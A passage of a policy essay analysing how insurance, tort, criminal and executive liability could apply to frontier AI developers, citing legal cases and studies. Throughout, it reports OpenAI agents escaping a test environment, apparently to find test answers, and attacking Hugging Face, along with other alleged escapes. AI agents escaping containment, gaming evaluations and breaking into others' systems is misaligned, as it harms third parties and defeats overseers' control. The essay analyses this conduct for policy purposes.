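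There is reasonable evidence that requiring companies to carry insurance or post bonds reduces smaller accidents. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied underground fuel tanks in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011). Many American states ran funds that paid for leaks and charged owners about the same whatever the condition of their tanks. When Michigan closed its fund and owners had to buy private insurance priced by risk, leaks fell by more than 20 percent compared with neighbouring states. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) found that after Texas made oil and gas producers post a bond, many producers with poor environmental records left the business and the remaining producers abandoned fewer wells.

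Insurers could price coverage for fuel tanks because they had records of thousands of leaks. Nobody has comparable records for frontier models, and an insurer would have to judge the developer's containment system itself. Baker and Griffith found that directors' liability insurers rarely do that kind of checking. Compulsory insurance could still work for moderate harms, such as attacks on other companies' networks, where claims would be frequent enough for insurers to learn from them.

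AI developers could cover somewhat larger losses by pooling them, as American nuclear operators do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor carries private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide what else to do. A shared fund would give AI developers a reason to care about each other's safety, but there are so few frontier developers that each would have to contribute a great deal.

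### Whether punitive damages would help

Since a court can't collect after a catastrophe, Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then still have the money to pay for the risk it took.

In the example, suppose the same weakness in containment also causes minor break-ins, and the $1 billion system cuts the chance of one from 50 percent to 25 percent. A punitive award of $3 billion after a break-in would make the system worth another $750 million to the developer. Together with the $250 million it already saves under strict liability, that equals the system's cost. The developer can afford $3 billion, so the judgment-proof problem does not arise.

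American law makes such a punitive award very difficult. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company is liable for punitive damages only if a senior person took part in or approved the misconduct. Weil would remove the need for malice. The US Supreme Court also said in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. If the break-in caused $10 million of damage, a $3 billion award would be 300 times the compensation. An earlier ruling, TXO v. Alliance (1993), allowed courts to consider the likely harm from the defendant's plan as well as the actual harm. It is unclear how far courts would extend this to a 1 percent chance of a disaster that did not happen.

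The idea also depends on small accidents having the same causes as large ones. This seems likely when agents escape a test environment, but less likely when a model helps a terrorist make a weapon, because that kind of harm might have no minor version. A court can also make the award only if a victim sues, and Hugging Face chose not to.

### Limits on liability in return for safety measures

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability instead. Illinois bill SB 3444, introduced in 2026, would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on safety, security and transparency. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed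 it. OpenAI said the approach focused on serious harms while letting people and businesses use the technology, and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules.

The case for such a limit is that developers can't plan around an unpredictable jury verdict, and that with a clear list of duties they would know what to do. But SB 3444 would require very little in return. In the worked example, a developer could publish its reports, skip the containment system and still owe nothing for a careless disaster, so the system would save it no money. The threshold is also strange, because a careless developer could be liable for an accident that destroyed $900 million of property but not for one that destroyed $2 billion.

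Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI policy in the White House, proposed a more demanding scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government would license private organisations to write safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. The government would audit the private organisations and could revoke the licence of any that did its job badly.

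If a certificate required the containment system in the example, a developer would avoid $500 million in liability by installing it, just as it would under a perfect negligence rule. Specialists would set the standard in advance and could revise it as models change, whereas in a negligence suit a judge and jury decide it after the event. Ball's scheme would therefore be an improvement if courts are poor at judging AI safety and the private organisations are good at it.

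The main worry is that developers would choose their own regulator. An organisation that depends on their fees has a reason to set easy standards, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The threat of losing its licence should restrain it only if the government knows enough to spot a weak standard, and the scheme exists partly because governments lack that expertise. Victims of misuse would also lose their claim against the developer, and the public would lose the evidence that lawsuits uncover. A legislature could make certified developers pay into a fund to compensate victims.

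Ball's protection covers misuse by other people, so it would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during OpenAI's own test. SB 3444 would not have applied either, because the damage was far below its threshold. Under either scheme, a developer would remain liable for that kind of accident, though the victim would have to sue.

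## Criminal prosecution of the company

Prosecutors can bring charges whether or not the victim sues, so Hugging Face's decision not to sue would not have stopped them from charging OpenAI. But they would have had difficulty identifying a crime that the company committed. Courts convict a company by attributing to it what its people did and intended, but AI agents carried out the July attack, and OpenAI says nobody at the company intended it.

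A conviction can do more to a company than a fine under SB 53. It publicly condemns the company, can make it lose government contracts, and lets a judge put it on probation and order reforms. But in the largest American cases, prosecutors often settle without a conviction, and researchers disagree about what those settlements achieve.

### How a company commits a crime

In the United States, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee or other agent commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railway whose staff had given a sugar company illegal rebates. Lawyers call the rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". It applies even if the employee is junior or the company had forbidden the conduct. A strong compliance programme doesn't prevent a conviction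 either, but prosecutors consider it when deciding whether to bring charges, and it reduces the fine under the sentencing guidelines.

The English rule is narrower. In 1971 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, overturned Tesco's conviction over a misleading price because the person at fault was a shop manager, not one of the people who directed the company. That rule favoured large companies, whose directors rarely commit the crime themselves. Since 2023 Parliament has widened it, starting with economic crimes, so that a company is also liable for a crime by a senior manager acting within their authority.

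### Why an AI agent's act fits neither rule

Both rules require a person who committed the crime. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, points out that anyone who had done what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a series of offences. But an AI agent is neither an employee nor a senior manager, and the law does not recognise it as having a guilty mind, so a court has no crime to attribute to the company.

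A prosecutor could look for a guilty employee instead. But the main federal hacking law covers people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not do that. The prosecutor might combine what different employees knew, as a federal appeals court allowed in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England. But even the combined knowledge of the OpenAI team that saw the signs in May and the leaders who responded in July seems to have been only that agents could get out. Courts have also been much less willing to piece together an intention from several employees than to add up what they knew.

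The gap does not cover every crime that involves an AI system. If an employee tells an agent to hack a competitor, the employee's intent can make the company guilty, just as if the employee had used any other program. Some crimes require only serious carelessness. The California utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. If escaped agents shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, prosecutors could ask whether somebody had been criminally negligent in restarting the test. The gap is widest for hacking and fraud, which normally require intent but which AI agents can carry out without anyone's instructions.

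### How a case ends

American prosecutors with evidence against a company can drop the case, go to trial or settle. Trials are rare. The table shows the three usual types of settlement.

| Settlement | Is the company convicted? | What it must do | The court's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea | Yes | Admit the crime, pay a fine and often serve a period of probation | A judge accepts the plea and passes sentence |
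| Deferred prosecution agreement | No, if it keeps the agreement | Pay, cooperate and carry out reforms, usually for two or three years | Prosecutors file a charge, but the judge has little power over the terms |
| Non-prosecution agreement | No, if it keeps the agreement | Much the same as in a deferred prosecution agreement | None, because prosecutors file no charge |

Under either kind of agreement, the company almost always admits the facts. If it breaks the agreement, prosecutors can bring the original case and can usually use those admissions as evidence. Of 127 sampled agreements with American public companies, 88 required a new or improved compliance programme and 36 required an outside monitor.

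Agreements became common after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. A jury had convicted it of obstructing justice over its work for Enron, and about 28,000 people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. Prosecutors have since argued that agreements spare employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff tested the fear that a conviction is a "corporate death penalty" and found that none of the companies he studied, all convicted between 2001 and 2010, had gone out of business because of their convictions. But prosecutors may have avoided convicting the companies most likely to collapse, so his finding does not prove that every company would survive a conviction.

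Haugh and McCartney report in *DPA Discounts* that from 2012 to 2021 American prosecutors averaged 136 corporate convictions and 38 agreements a year. In 2021 the average agreement brought in about $142 million, compared with $11 million for the other settlements. An AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would probably ask for an agreement, especially if it sold its models to the government.

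### Whether agreements prevent further crimes

The best available comparison is *Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023), an accounting study of American public companies that settled federal criminal cases. It followed the companies from 2003 to 2018 and compared each one's record before and after its first settlement. A company's chance of committing a crime in a given year that led to a federal prosecution fell by 14 percentage points after an agreement but hardly changed after a guilty plea.

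Part of that difference may come from how the study counts crimes. Every company in the sample had committed a prosecuted crime before it settled. If its earlier record includes that crime, as Shirley's definition suggests, the record would improve even if the settlement achieved nothing, and it would improve most at companies whose original crime had lasted longest. Agreements resolved 38 of the 43 foreign-bribery cases, in which the crime can run for years, whereas guilty pleas resolved 30 of the 34 environmental cases, in which a spill can be over in a day. When Shirley looked only at financial crimes, the estimated falls after agreements and pleas were similar, although the estimate for pleas was very imprecise.

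Shirley's other main finding is that companies were 7 percentage points more likely to violate a regulation in a given year after an agreement, while companies that pleaded guilty showed no change. This suggests that agreements stop serious crimes but not lesser ones. However, a gap that large would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time if the two groups did not differ, which is too often for most researchers to rely on. Among companies prosecuted for financial crimes, violations rose more after pleas than after agreements.

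A bigger problem is that prosecutors choose which companies get an agreement and do not publish their reasons. Companies with agreements had average assets of about $75 billion, compared with $28 billion for those that pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also favour companies that cooperate and have already begun to reform, and these might have committed fewer crimes even without an agreement. Shirley therefore describes her results as associations rather than effects of the agreements. She suggests that the reforms in the agreements may explain the fall in prosecutions, but she found no significant extra benefit from requiring a compliance programme, a compliance officer or a monitor.

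Fewer prosecutions may also mean that prosecutors became more lenient. The advocacy group Public Citizen argues this in *Soft on Corporate Crime*, its 2019 review of 535 agreements signed since 1992. The review found only seven cases in which the Justice Department had acted against a company for breaching an agreement by breaking the law again, and in four of them the department merely extended the agreement. Yet 12 companies had faced a new federal criminal case before their earlier agreement expired. If prosecutors tend to overlook new crimes by companies with agreements, Shirley's measure would fall even if conduct did not improve. One of her results supports this explanation, since agreements reached by the federal prosecutors in Manhattan, who have a reputation for toughness, led to more later prosecutions than other agreements.

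Public Citizen also counted 38 companies that faced another federal criminal case after an agreement, 24 of which received another agreement. The group concludes that agreements do not prevent repeat offending. But if each of the remaining agreements involved a different company, the 38 make up only about 8 percent of all companies with agreements. The review does not compare them with similar convicted companies, and 36 of the 38 have been among the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. A bank with 200,000 employees has far more chances to offend again than a small manufacturer, however prosecutors treat it.

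### What companies pay under an agreement

Federal guidelines set a fine by multiplying a base amount, usually close to what the company gained, by a factor that depends on how blameworthy the company was. The telecommunications company VimpelCom, for example, gained $523 million by bribing officials in Uzbekistan. That gain was its base fine, and multipliers of 1.6 and 3.2 gave a range from $837 million to $1.67 billion. In 2016 VimpelCom agreed to pay $460 million, which was 45 percent below the minimum and less than it had gained.

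Haugh and McCartney found the same pattern in foreign-bribery agreements since 2011. In 44 of the 55 they analysed, the company paid less than the bottom of its range, and no company paid more than the top. The median discount was 25 percent, and in 16 cases the penalty was smaller than the base fine. Under the deterrence condition, a penalty below the gain would not deter a company that cared only about money, even if it were certain to be caught.

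Haugh and McCartney acknowledge that the comparison leaves out other payments. VimpelCom also gave up profits to American and Dutch authorities, which brought its total payments to about $795 million. At that total, bribery would still have been worthwhile unless the company had expected at least a 66 percent chance of being caught ($523 million divided by $795 million).

Haugh and McCartney conclude that prosecutors give a discount of about 25 percent out of habit, regardless of the company's conduct. A former prosecutor told them that negotiators rely on rules of thumb and on what feels right. Their statistical evidence is less conclusive. They found no significant link between blameworthiness and the size of the penalty, but their model treats blameworthiness as adding a fixed sum, whereas the guidelines use it to multiply the base fine. A few enormous cases could easily hide the effect.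 The sample also contains only companies that received agreements. If prosecutors offer agreements mainly to companies that cooperate, the discounts may be similar partly because the companies behaved similarly, particularly since department policy from 2016 allowed up to 25 percent for companies that cooperated but had not reported themselves.

The same policy offered companies that did report themselves 50 percent off the minimum fine, which is a weak incentive. Suppose the minimum is $100 million and the authorities have a 30 percent chance of discovering the crime on their own. A company that reports pays $50 million. One that stays silent but cooperates if caught pays $75 million, so its expected cost is $22.5 million. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeds two thirds. In 2023 the department raised the maximum discounts to 75 percent with self-reporting and 50 percent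 without, which lowers that threshold to one half. The policy also offers a much better reason to report, the prospect that prosecutors will drop the case, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as the involvement of senior managers.

An agreement with a low fine can still be costly for a company. *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019) compared 109 companies that had signed agreements to 496 that a government body had taken to court. Three years later, shareholder returns were 21 percentage points lower in the first group, and the changes in sales and staff numbers were each about 11 points lower. These preliminary results challenge the idea that agreements protect workers and investors.

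However, the second group includes any company that a government body had sued, possibly over something much less serious than a crime, so the comparison is not between agreements and convictions. Prosecutors are also more likely to offer an agreement to a company that a conviction would badly damage, and such a company may do poorly with or without an agreement. The researchers recognise this problem. They measured financial performance rather than compliance, and some losses could be a good sign, since a company that stops paying bribes will probably lose the contracts that the bribes had won.

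### Treating an AI system like an employee

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes closing the gap for AI by extending the American rule. As Slabe describes the proposal, the law should treat an AI system's conduct as the company's if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. A court could infer the necessary state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

The proposal begins with the claim that companies no longer act only through people, which is hard to dispute after some 700 agents attacked Hugging Face without an employee taking part. The present rule also creates a bad incentive to automate the jobs in which crimes are most likely, because a company is liable for a crime by its sales staff but not for the same act by a software sales agent.

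The condition of control is harder to apply. OpenAI could switch its agents off, but for much of the time it did not know what they were doing. It had control if control means the power to stop a system. But if control means directing what the system does, the rule would not cover escapes, which are among the events that most need covering. With a chatbot, the developer chooses the training and safeguards while the user chooses the questions, so a court could plausibly find that either of them controlled the result.

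The benefit requirement is similarly hard to apply. For employees, American courts ask whether the person meant to benefit the company. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to a test, and a developer gains nothing from a score its model obtained by cheating. It is unclear what courts would ask instead about an agent pursuing a high score.

Inferring a state of mind from a pattern may be the weakest step. A single attack doesn't establish a pattern. California alleges about 80 escapes, but a prosecutor would need to work out what the agents did each time and show that the escapes were alike. Slabe notes that METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has described such an inquiry as complex and expensive. Repeated escapes would also be better evidence that a company contained its agents badly than that it meant to hack anyone.

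Slabe also objects that under this approach the quality of a company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. That is already true when an employee commits the crime, so the objection applies to the American rule in general, but it has more force for AI. An employer can choose its staff, train them and expect most of them to obey the law, while no developer yet knows how to make an AI agent obey it reliably. A careful developer could therefore be convicted quite often, and if careful and careless companies were both convicted, a conviction would carry little condemnation.

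### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe, who as a policy adviser in Australia led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences, would create a new crime modelled on British law. Since September 2025, a large organisation in the United Kingdom has been guilty of an offence if an employee or other person acting for it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Failure-to-prevent offences of this kind punish a company for its own poor precautions. In Slabe's version for AI, the prosecution would have to prove that:

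- an AI system's conduct caused or materially contributed to harm above a threshold in the statute, whatever the system knew or intended;
- the company had developed the system and deployed it, which would include using it internally.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Under the British offence, it must show that this is more likely than not (the "balance of probabilities"). The defence would also cover precautions to stop a system from helping or encouraging someone else to cause the harm.

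This structure avoids the question of what an AI agent intended, and it covers internal tests. The harm threshold is more of a problem because it excludes near misses, even though Slabe asks how many of them society will tolerate. It might also have excluded the attack on Hugging Face, because the damage was small. Legislators could lower the threshold, but that would expose developers to prosecution for many minor harms caused by chatbots.

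Under US federal law, a bank commits a crime if it wilfully fails to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, whether or not the failure causes harm. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 in a case about such a failure. A similar law for AI could cover a developer that deliberately ran dangerous tests without monitoring, even if no agent escaped. But prosecutors would have to prove wilfulness, a requirement Slabe's offence is designed to avoid, and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident describes misunderstanding rather than a deliberate breach.

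Someone would still have to decide which precautions are reasonable. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed before, and Meta made a similar disclosure. OpenAI could therefore argue that its containment was no worse than its competitors'. That argument might fail, because courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In a 1932 negligence case, Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. A jury could likewise find a developer careless for not switching on monitoring software it already owned.

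**The burden of proof.** Under his proposed offence, Slabe would require the developer to prove that its containment was reasonable, because the developer has the evidence. A jury that could not decide would then have to convict, whereas it would have to acquit if the prosecution had to prove carelessness. The rule would also help with the problem that a company punished for what it finds may stop looking, because a developer without logs would struggle to prove what it had done. But logs can also show that a company ignored a warning, so developers would still have some reason not to keep them.

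In the United States, the reversed burden would face a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court held in Patterson v. New York (1977) that a state can require a defendant to prove some defences, but the prosecution must still prove every element of the crime. Slabe calls his proposal, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden reversed. A developer would cite that description to argue that negligence is an element of the crime, and that Congress cannot shift the burden of proof to the defendant by calling care a defence. A court might still uphold the offence, because the statute would define the crime as causing harm and treat care as an excuse.

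Slabe considered and rejected strict criminal liability, which would allow no defence. He thinks that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express and discourage useful work. But he supports strict liability for simpler breaches, such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit.

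### Britain's experience with these offences

Parliament created the first of the British offences, failing to prevent bribery, in 2010. Companies accused of it have mostly settled. Sweett Group, a construction consultancy, pleaded guilty and paid £2.25 million in 2016, and the oil services company Petrofac pleaded guilty and paid £77 million in 2021. Rolls-Royce (2017) and Airbus (2020) signed deferred prosecution agreements that included the offence. In Britain a judge must find that such an agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair.

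Skansen Interiors, a small London refurbishment company, put the defence to a jury in 2018. Its new chief executive had discovered bribes, and the company had reported them to the police. The company argued that, with about 30 people in an open-plan office, it did not need elaborate anti-bribery procedures. The jury convicted it. By then the company was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

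Skansen's case shows that an ordinary jury can judge whether precautions were reasonable, at least when the precautions are easy to understand. It also gave other companies a strong reason to write their procedures down. An AI developer would surely do the same, but a jury would find it much harder to judge whether a written containment plan was adequate. The case also discourages self-reporting, because prosecutors charged Skansen even though it had reported the bribes.

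Prosecutors have used the later offences even less. The tax evasion offence took effect in 2017, and the tax authority brought its first charge under it in 2025. The fraud offence, which is Slabe's model, is too new to have much of a record. Slabe expects convictions to be rare and says the purpose is to change how companies behave. That is a reasonable aim, but the number of convictions cannot show whether an offence achieves it, because few prosecutions could mean either that companies now prevent most bribery or that investigators seldom find it.

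### The investigations in Florida and Arizona

Florida is testing how far existing criminal law reaches. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and made it a criminal one two weeks later, according to CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The investigation concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. Infobae's *Florida impulsa sanciones penales contra empresas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that prosecutors read the conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the shooting. They say the chatbot told him the student union was busiest between 11:30 and 1:30, and that he opened fire during those hours. No court has tested these claims. The investigation now also covers the murder of two doctoral students at the University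 of South Florida. According to court records, the suspect had asked ChatGPT three days earlier how to dispose of a body.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the university shooting and has described it as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes (Engadget, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). The company has also argued that the chatbot answered Ikner's questions without encouraging him (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026).

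The attribution problem is at least as difficult here as in the Hugging Face attack. To convict OpenAI of helping to commit murder, Florida would normally have to show that somebody at the company intended to help. Uthmeier seems to be looking for such a person. In September he said his office was asking how the chatbot's designers made their choices, what they intended and how much executives knew, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). Evidence that staff knew ChatGPT was helping people plan attacks would strengthen a case based on extreme carelessness, but it would not come close to proving that anyone wanted this attack to happen.

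At the same time, Uthmeier proposed a new law under which a company would be criminally liable if it had "practical control" over an AI product that took part in a crime. Control could come from the product's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of business in the state. Nobody had drafted the bill by early September, and legislators will not consider it before their regular session in March 2027 unless the state calls a special one.

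The outline is closer to Diamantis's idea than to Slabe's, because it ties liability to control and mentions no defence for a company that took reasonable precautions. If the final bill has no such defence, a developer whose chatbot refused 9,999 dangerous requests and answered one could be as guilty as a developer whose chatbot answered them all. The bill would also need to define when a chatbot takes part in a crime. A library does not take part in a burglary by lending a book about locks, but a chatbot that helps someone choose a weapon, a place and a time gives more specific help.

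Uthmeier announced another round of subpoenas in September, for both the criminal investigation and the civil suit. A late-October article in Hindustan Times about Florida's cases against technology companies mentions no criminal charge against OpenAI.

Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies on November 18, 2026, two days after California sued. Her office is investigating signs that AI agents entered banks' systems without permission, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026). Mayes did not name the banks or the other companies, and her office has not decided whether to bring charges.

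A prosecution would depend largely on who was running the agents. If they had escaped from a developer's own tests, prosecutors would have to look for a guilty employee, as in the Hugging Face attack. If bank customers had asked agents to log in to their accounts, the developer could argue that it had only supplied a tool and that the customers had given permission. But large American banks had already begun blocking outside agents from customers' accounts in October, so an agent could do what a customer asked and still be accessing the account against the bank's wishes.

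## Personal liability of executives

A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, but a prison sentence, a professional ban or a loss of pay falls on the person who made the decision. The executive in the earlier example gains a $200,000 bonus by skipping a safety fix and expects to lose only $6,000 through her shares. To deter her, a personal sanction with a 10 percent chance of being imposed would have to be about as bad for her as losing $2 million, which a few months in prison might well be. But authorities often find it harder to identify the responsible person than the responsible company. If the chance were only 2 percent, the sanction would have to be about as bad as losing $10 million.

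There is good historical evidence that managers take fewer risks when their own money is at stake. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, 2021) examines New England banks in the 1860s and 1870s. New laws had protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change, so bankers who married later had less to lose if their banks failed. Banks run by these men borrowed more heavily, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The difference was largest where the wife came from a wealthy family, which supports the view that personal liability explains it. The study does not cover the threat of prison or risks to the public, though.

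Directors now seldom lose their own money in shareholder suits, because insurers usually pay. Legislators have tried several kinds of penalty that are harder to pass on to others.

| Law | What the authority must prove about the executive | Most severe personal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US food and drug law (responsible corporate officer doctrine) | Power to prevent or correct the violation | One year in prison for a first offence |
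| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (signed certification) | Knowledge that the signed statement was wrong | 20 years in prison if wilful |
| UK Senior Managers Regime (named responsibility) | Failure to take reasonable steps in the manager's own area | Unlimited fine and a ban |
| US mine safety law | A wilful violation of a safety standard | One year in prison for a first offence |
| Workplace manslaughter law in Victoria, Australia | Negligence that caused a death | 25 years in prison |

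### Officers who could have prevented a violation

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an officer with the power to prevent a violation can be guilty of it without knowing about it. Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company that repackaged drugs and sold them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or impure, and a jury convicted him but not the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943, reasoning that the people who run a drug company can check its products far more easily than its customers can.

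United States v. Park (1975) applied the rule to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him, and found rodents again when they returned. Park said he had relied on his staff to deal with the problem. He was convicted and fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and held that officers must look for violations and correct them. As Slabe notes, an officer has a defence if he was powerless to prevent the violation.

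Later sentences have been heavier. In 2010, eggs from an Iowa company called Quality Egg caused a salmonella outbreak that sickened at least 1,900 people and led to the recall of more than 500 million eggs. Its owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter, who helped run it, pleaded guilty to selling contaminated food but did not admit knowing that the eggs were contaminated. In 2015 a judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. A divided appeal court upheld the sentences, partly because the two men knew or should have known about the dirty conditions on their farms.

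Prosecutions of this kind are rare, and prison sentences are even rarer. There does not seem to be a good study of whether the doctrine makes food or drugs safer. A serious outbreak also brings recalls, lawsuits and extra inspections, so the effect of an executive's conviction would be hard to isolate.

### Executives who sign a statement

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, senior executives claimed that they had not known what their accountants were doing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made that claim harder to make. The chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed American company must sign each quarterly and annual report, certifying that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the procedures meant to alert them to problems.

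Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive whom prosecutors charged with false certification. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and several testified that Scrushy had directed it. He said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge. Signing the certification was not enough to convict him, because prosecutors also had to prove he knew the accounts were false.

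Researchers have measured the effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a whole more successfully than the effects of requiring executives to certify financial reports. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated their accounts less after 2002 but did more to raise reported profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending, which are harder for auditors to challenge. *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones and found that the American companies took less risk after the Act. Neither study isolates the effect of certification, because the Act also changed the rules on auditors, boards and internal controls, and companies were reacting to the accounting scandals that led to it.

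Regulators ordered the largest companies to certify their accounts by a deadline in August 2002, and some missed it. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that investors reacted in much the same way to companies that met the deadline and companies that missed it. Either investors learned little from the certifications, or they already knew which companies to distrust.

### Managers who answer for a named function

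British regulators found it difficult to punish senior bankers after the 2008 financial crisis because responsibility was spread across committees. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to set out in writing, in advance, what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators must approve each manager. If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can take action against any senior manager who was responsible for that area and did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The original law required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to regulators in 2016.

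Carlos Abarca's case is probably the closest to a decision at an AI company. He was chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed and locked many people out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined Abarca £81,620 because he had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure anyone had checked them properly. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines. British rules forbid banks from paying regulators' fines for their employees. They also make banks hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for several years, so a manager can lose pay over a failure that emerges later.

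Regulators have fined only a handful of people under the regime. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. No good study seems to compare misconduct or risk-taking at similar firms inside and outside the regime.

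### Executives who commit safety crimes

In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Massey theory of disloyalty is named after the company. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, followed the mine unusually closely and received production figures throughout the day. At his trial in 2015, prosecutors used his memos and his own recordings of phone calls to show that he knew about repeated safety violations and chose to put production first.

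The jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and the judge imposed the maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The jury acquitted him of two charges of misleading investors and regulators about safety, which carried maximum sentences of 5 and 20 years. American law therefore allowed much longer prison sentences for lying about the mine's safety than for conspiring to violate safety standards.

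Before the sentence, coal mining deaths in the United States had fallen from 48 in 2010 to about a dozen in 2015. There were 8 in 2016 and 15 in 2017. There were too few deaths, and mines were closing too fast, to tell whether the conviction had any effect.

Most Australian states and territories now have a specific crime of workplace manslaughter, which can apply to a company and to its officers. Slabe says the laws he worked on exposed employers to fines in the tens of millions. The people convicted so far have mostly run small businesses. In 2022 a Queensland court sentenced Jeffrey Owens to five years in prison, suspended after 18 months, because a generator he was unloading with a forklift fell on a man and killed him. The owner of a small business is often present when an accident happens, while several layers of managers separate a large company's directors from the work.

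No good study appears to have compared workplace deaths between states that adopted these laws early and those that adopted them late. The laws started at different times, so such a comparison is possible in principle, but it would be difficult because workplace deaths are infrequent and many other rules changed in the same period.

### Who takes the blame

Critics of personal liability expect companies to shift the blame to compliance staff. Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram, paid $250,000 in 2017 and accepted a three-year ban from similar work for failing to stop outlets that were helping fraudsters. Yet MoneyGram had admitted that its sales department resisted proposals to close such outlets. At Massey, a subsidiary's president was sentenced to 42 months in prison and a mine security chief to three years, both far longer than Blankenship's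 sentence.

Prosecutors would answer that they often need to convict subordinates before they can prosecute top executives. The subsidiary's president told the court that Massey's chief executive had been involved in warning mines about inspections. A better safeguard is to attach liability to authority. Park's conviction depended on his power to fix the warehouse, and the British regime requires firms to name senior people as responsible for the most important functions. An AI law could likewise require the named officer to have the power to stop a test and pay for monitoring, which would rule out a head of safety whom the head of research can overrule.

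The same design would help with recruitment. Few people have the skills to assess a frontier model, and a talented engineer may refuse a post that combines legal risk with little control. Little reliable evidence exists on how often people in other industries refuse such posts. A developer can offer more pay and cover legal costs, but the engineer would probably care more about having the authority to cancel a test.

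A named officer will also want proof that they acted reasonably, so they will ask subordinates to sign statements about their own work. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, many finance chiefs collect a chain of signatures before adding their own. Much of that paperwork only protects the signatories, but anyone who signs honestly has to ask questions they might otherwise avoid. If an OpenAI manager had needed to certify in June 2026 that no agent had left its test environment that quarter, the team that saw agents reaching the internet in May would have had to reply.

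### Harm that nobody could foresee

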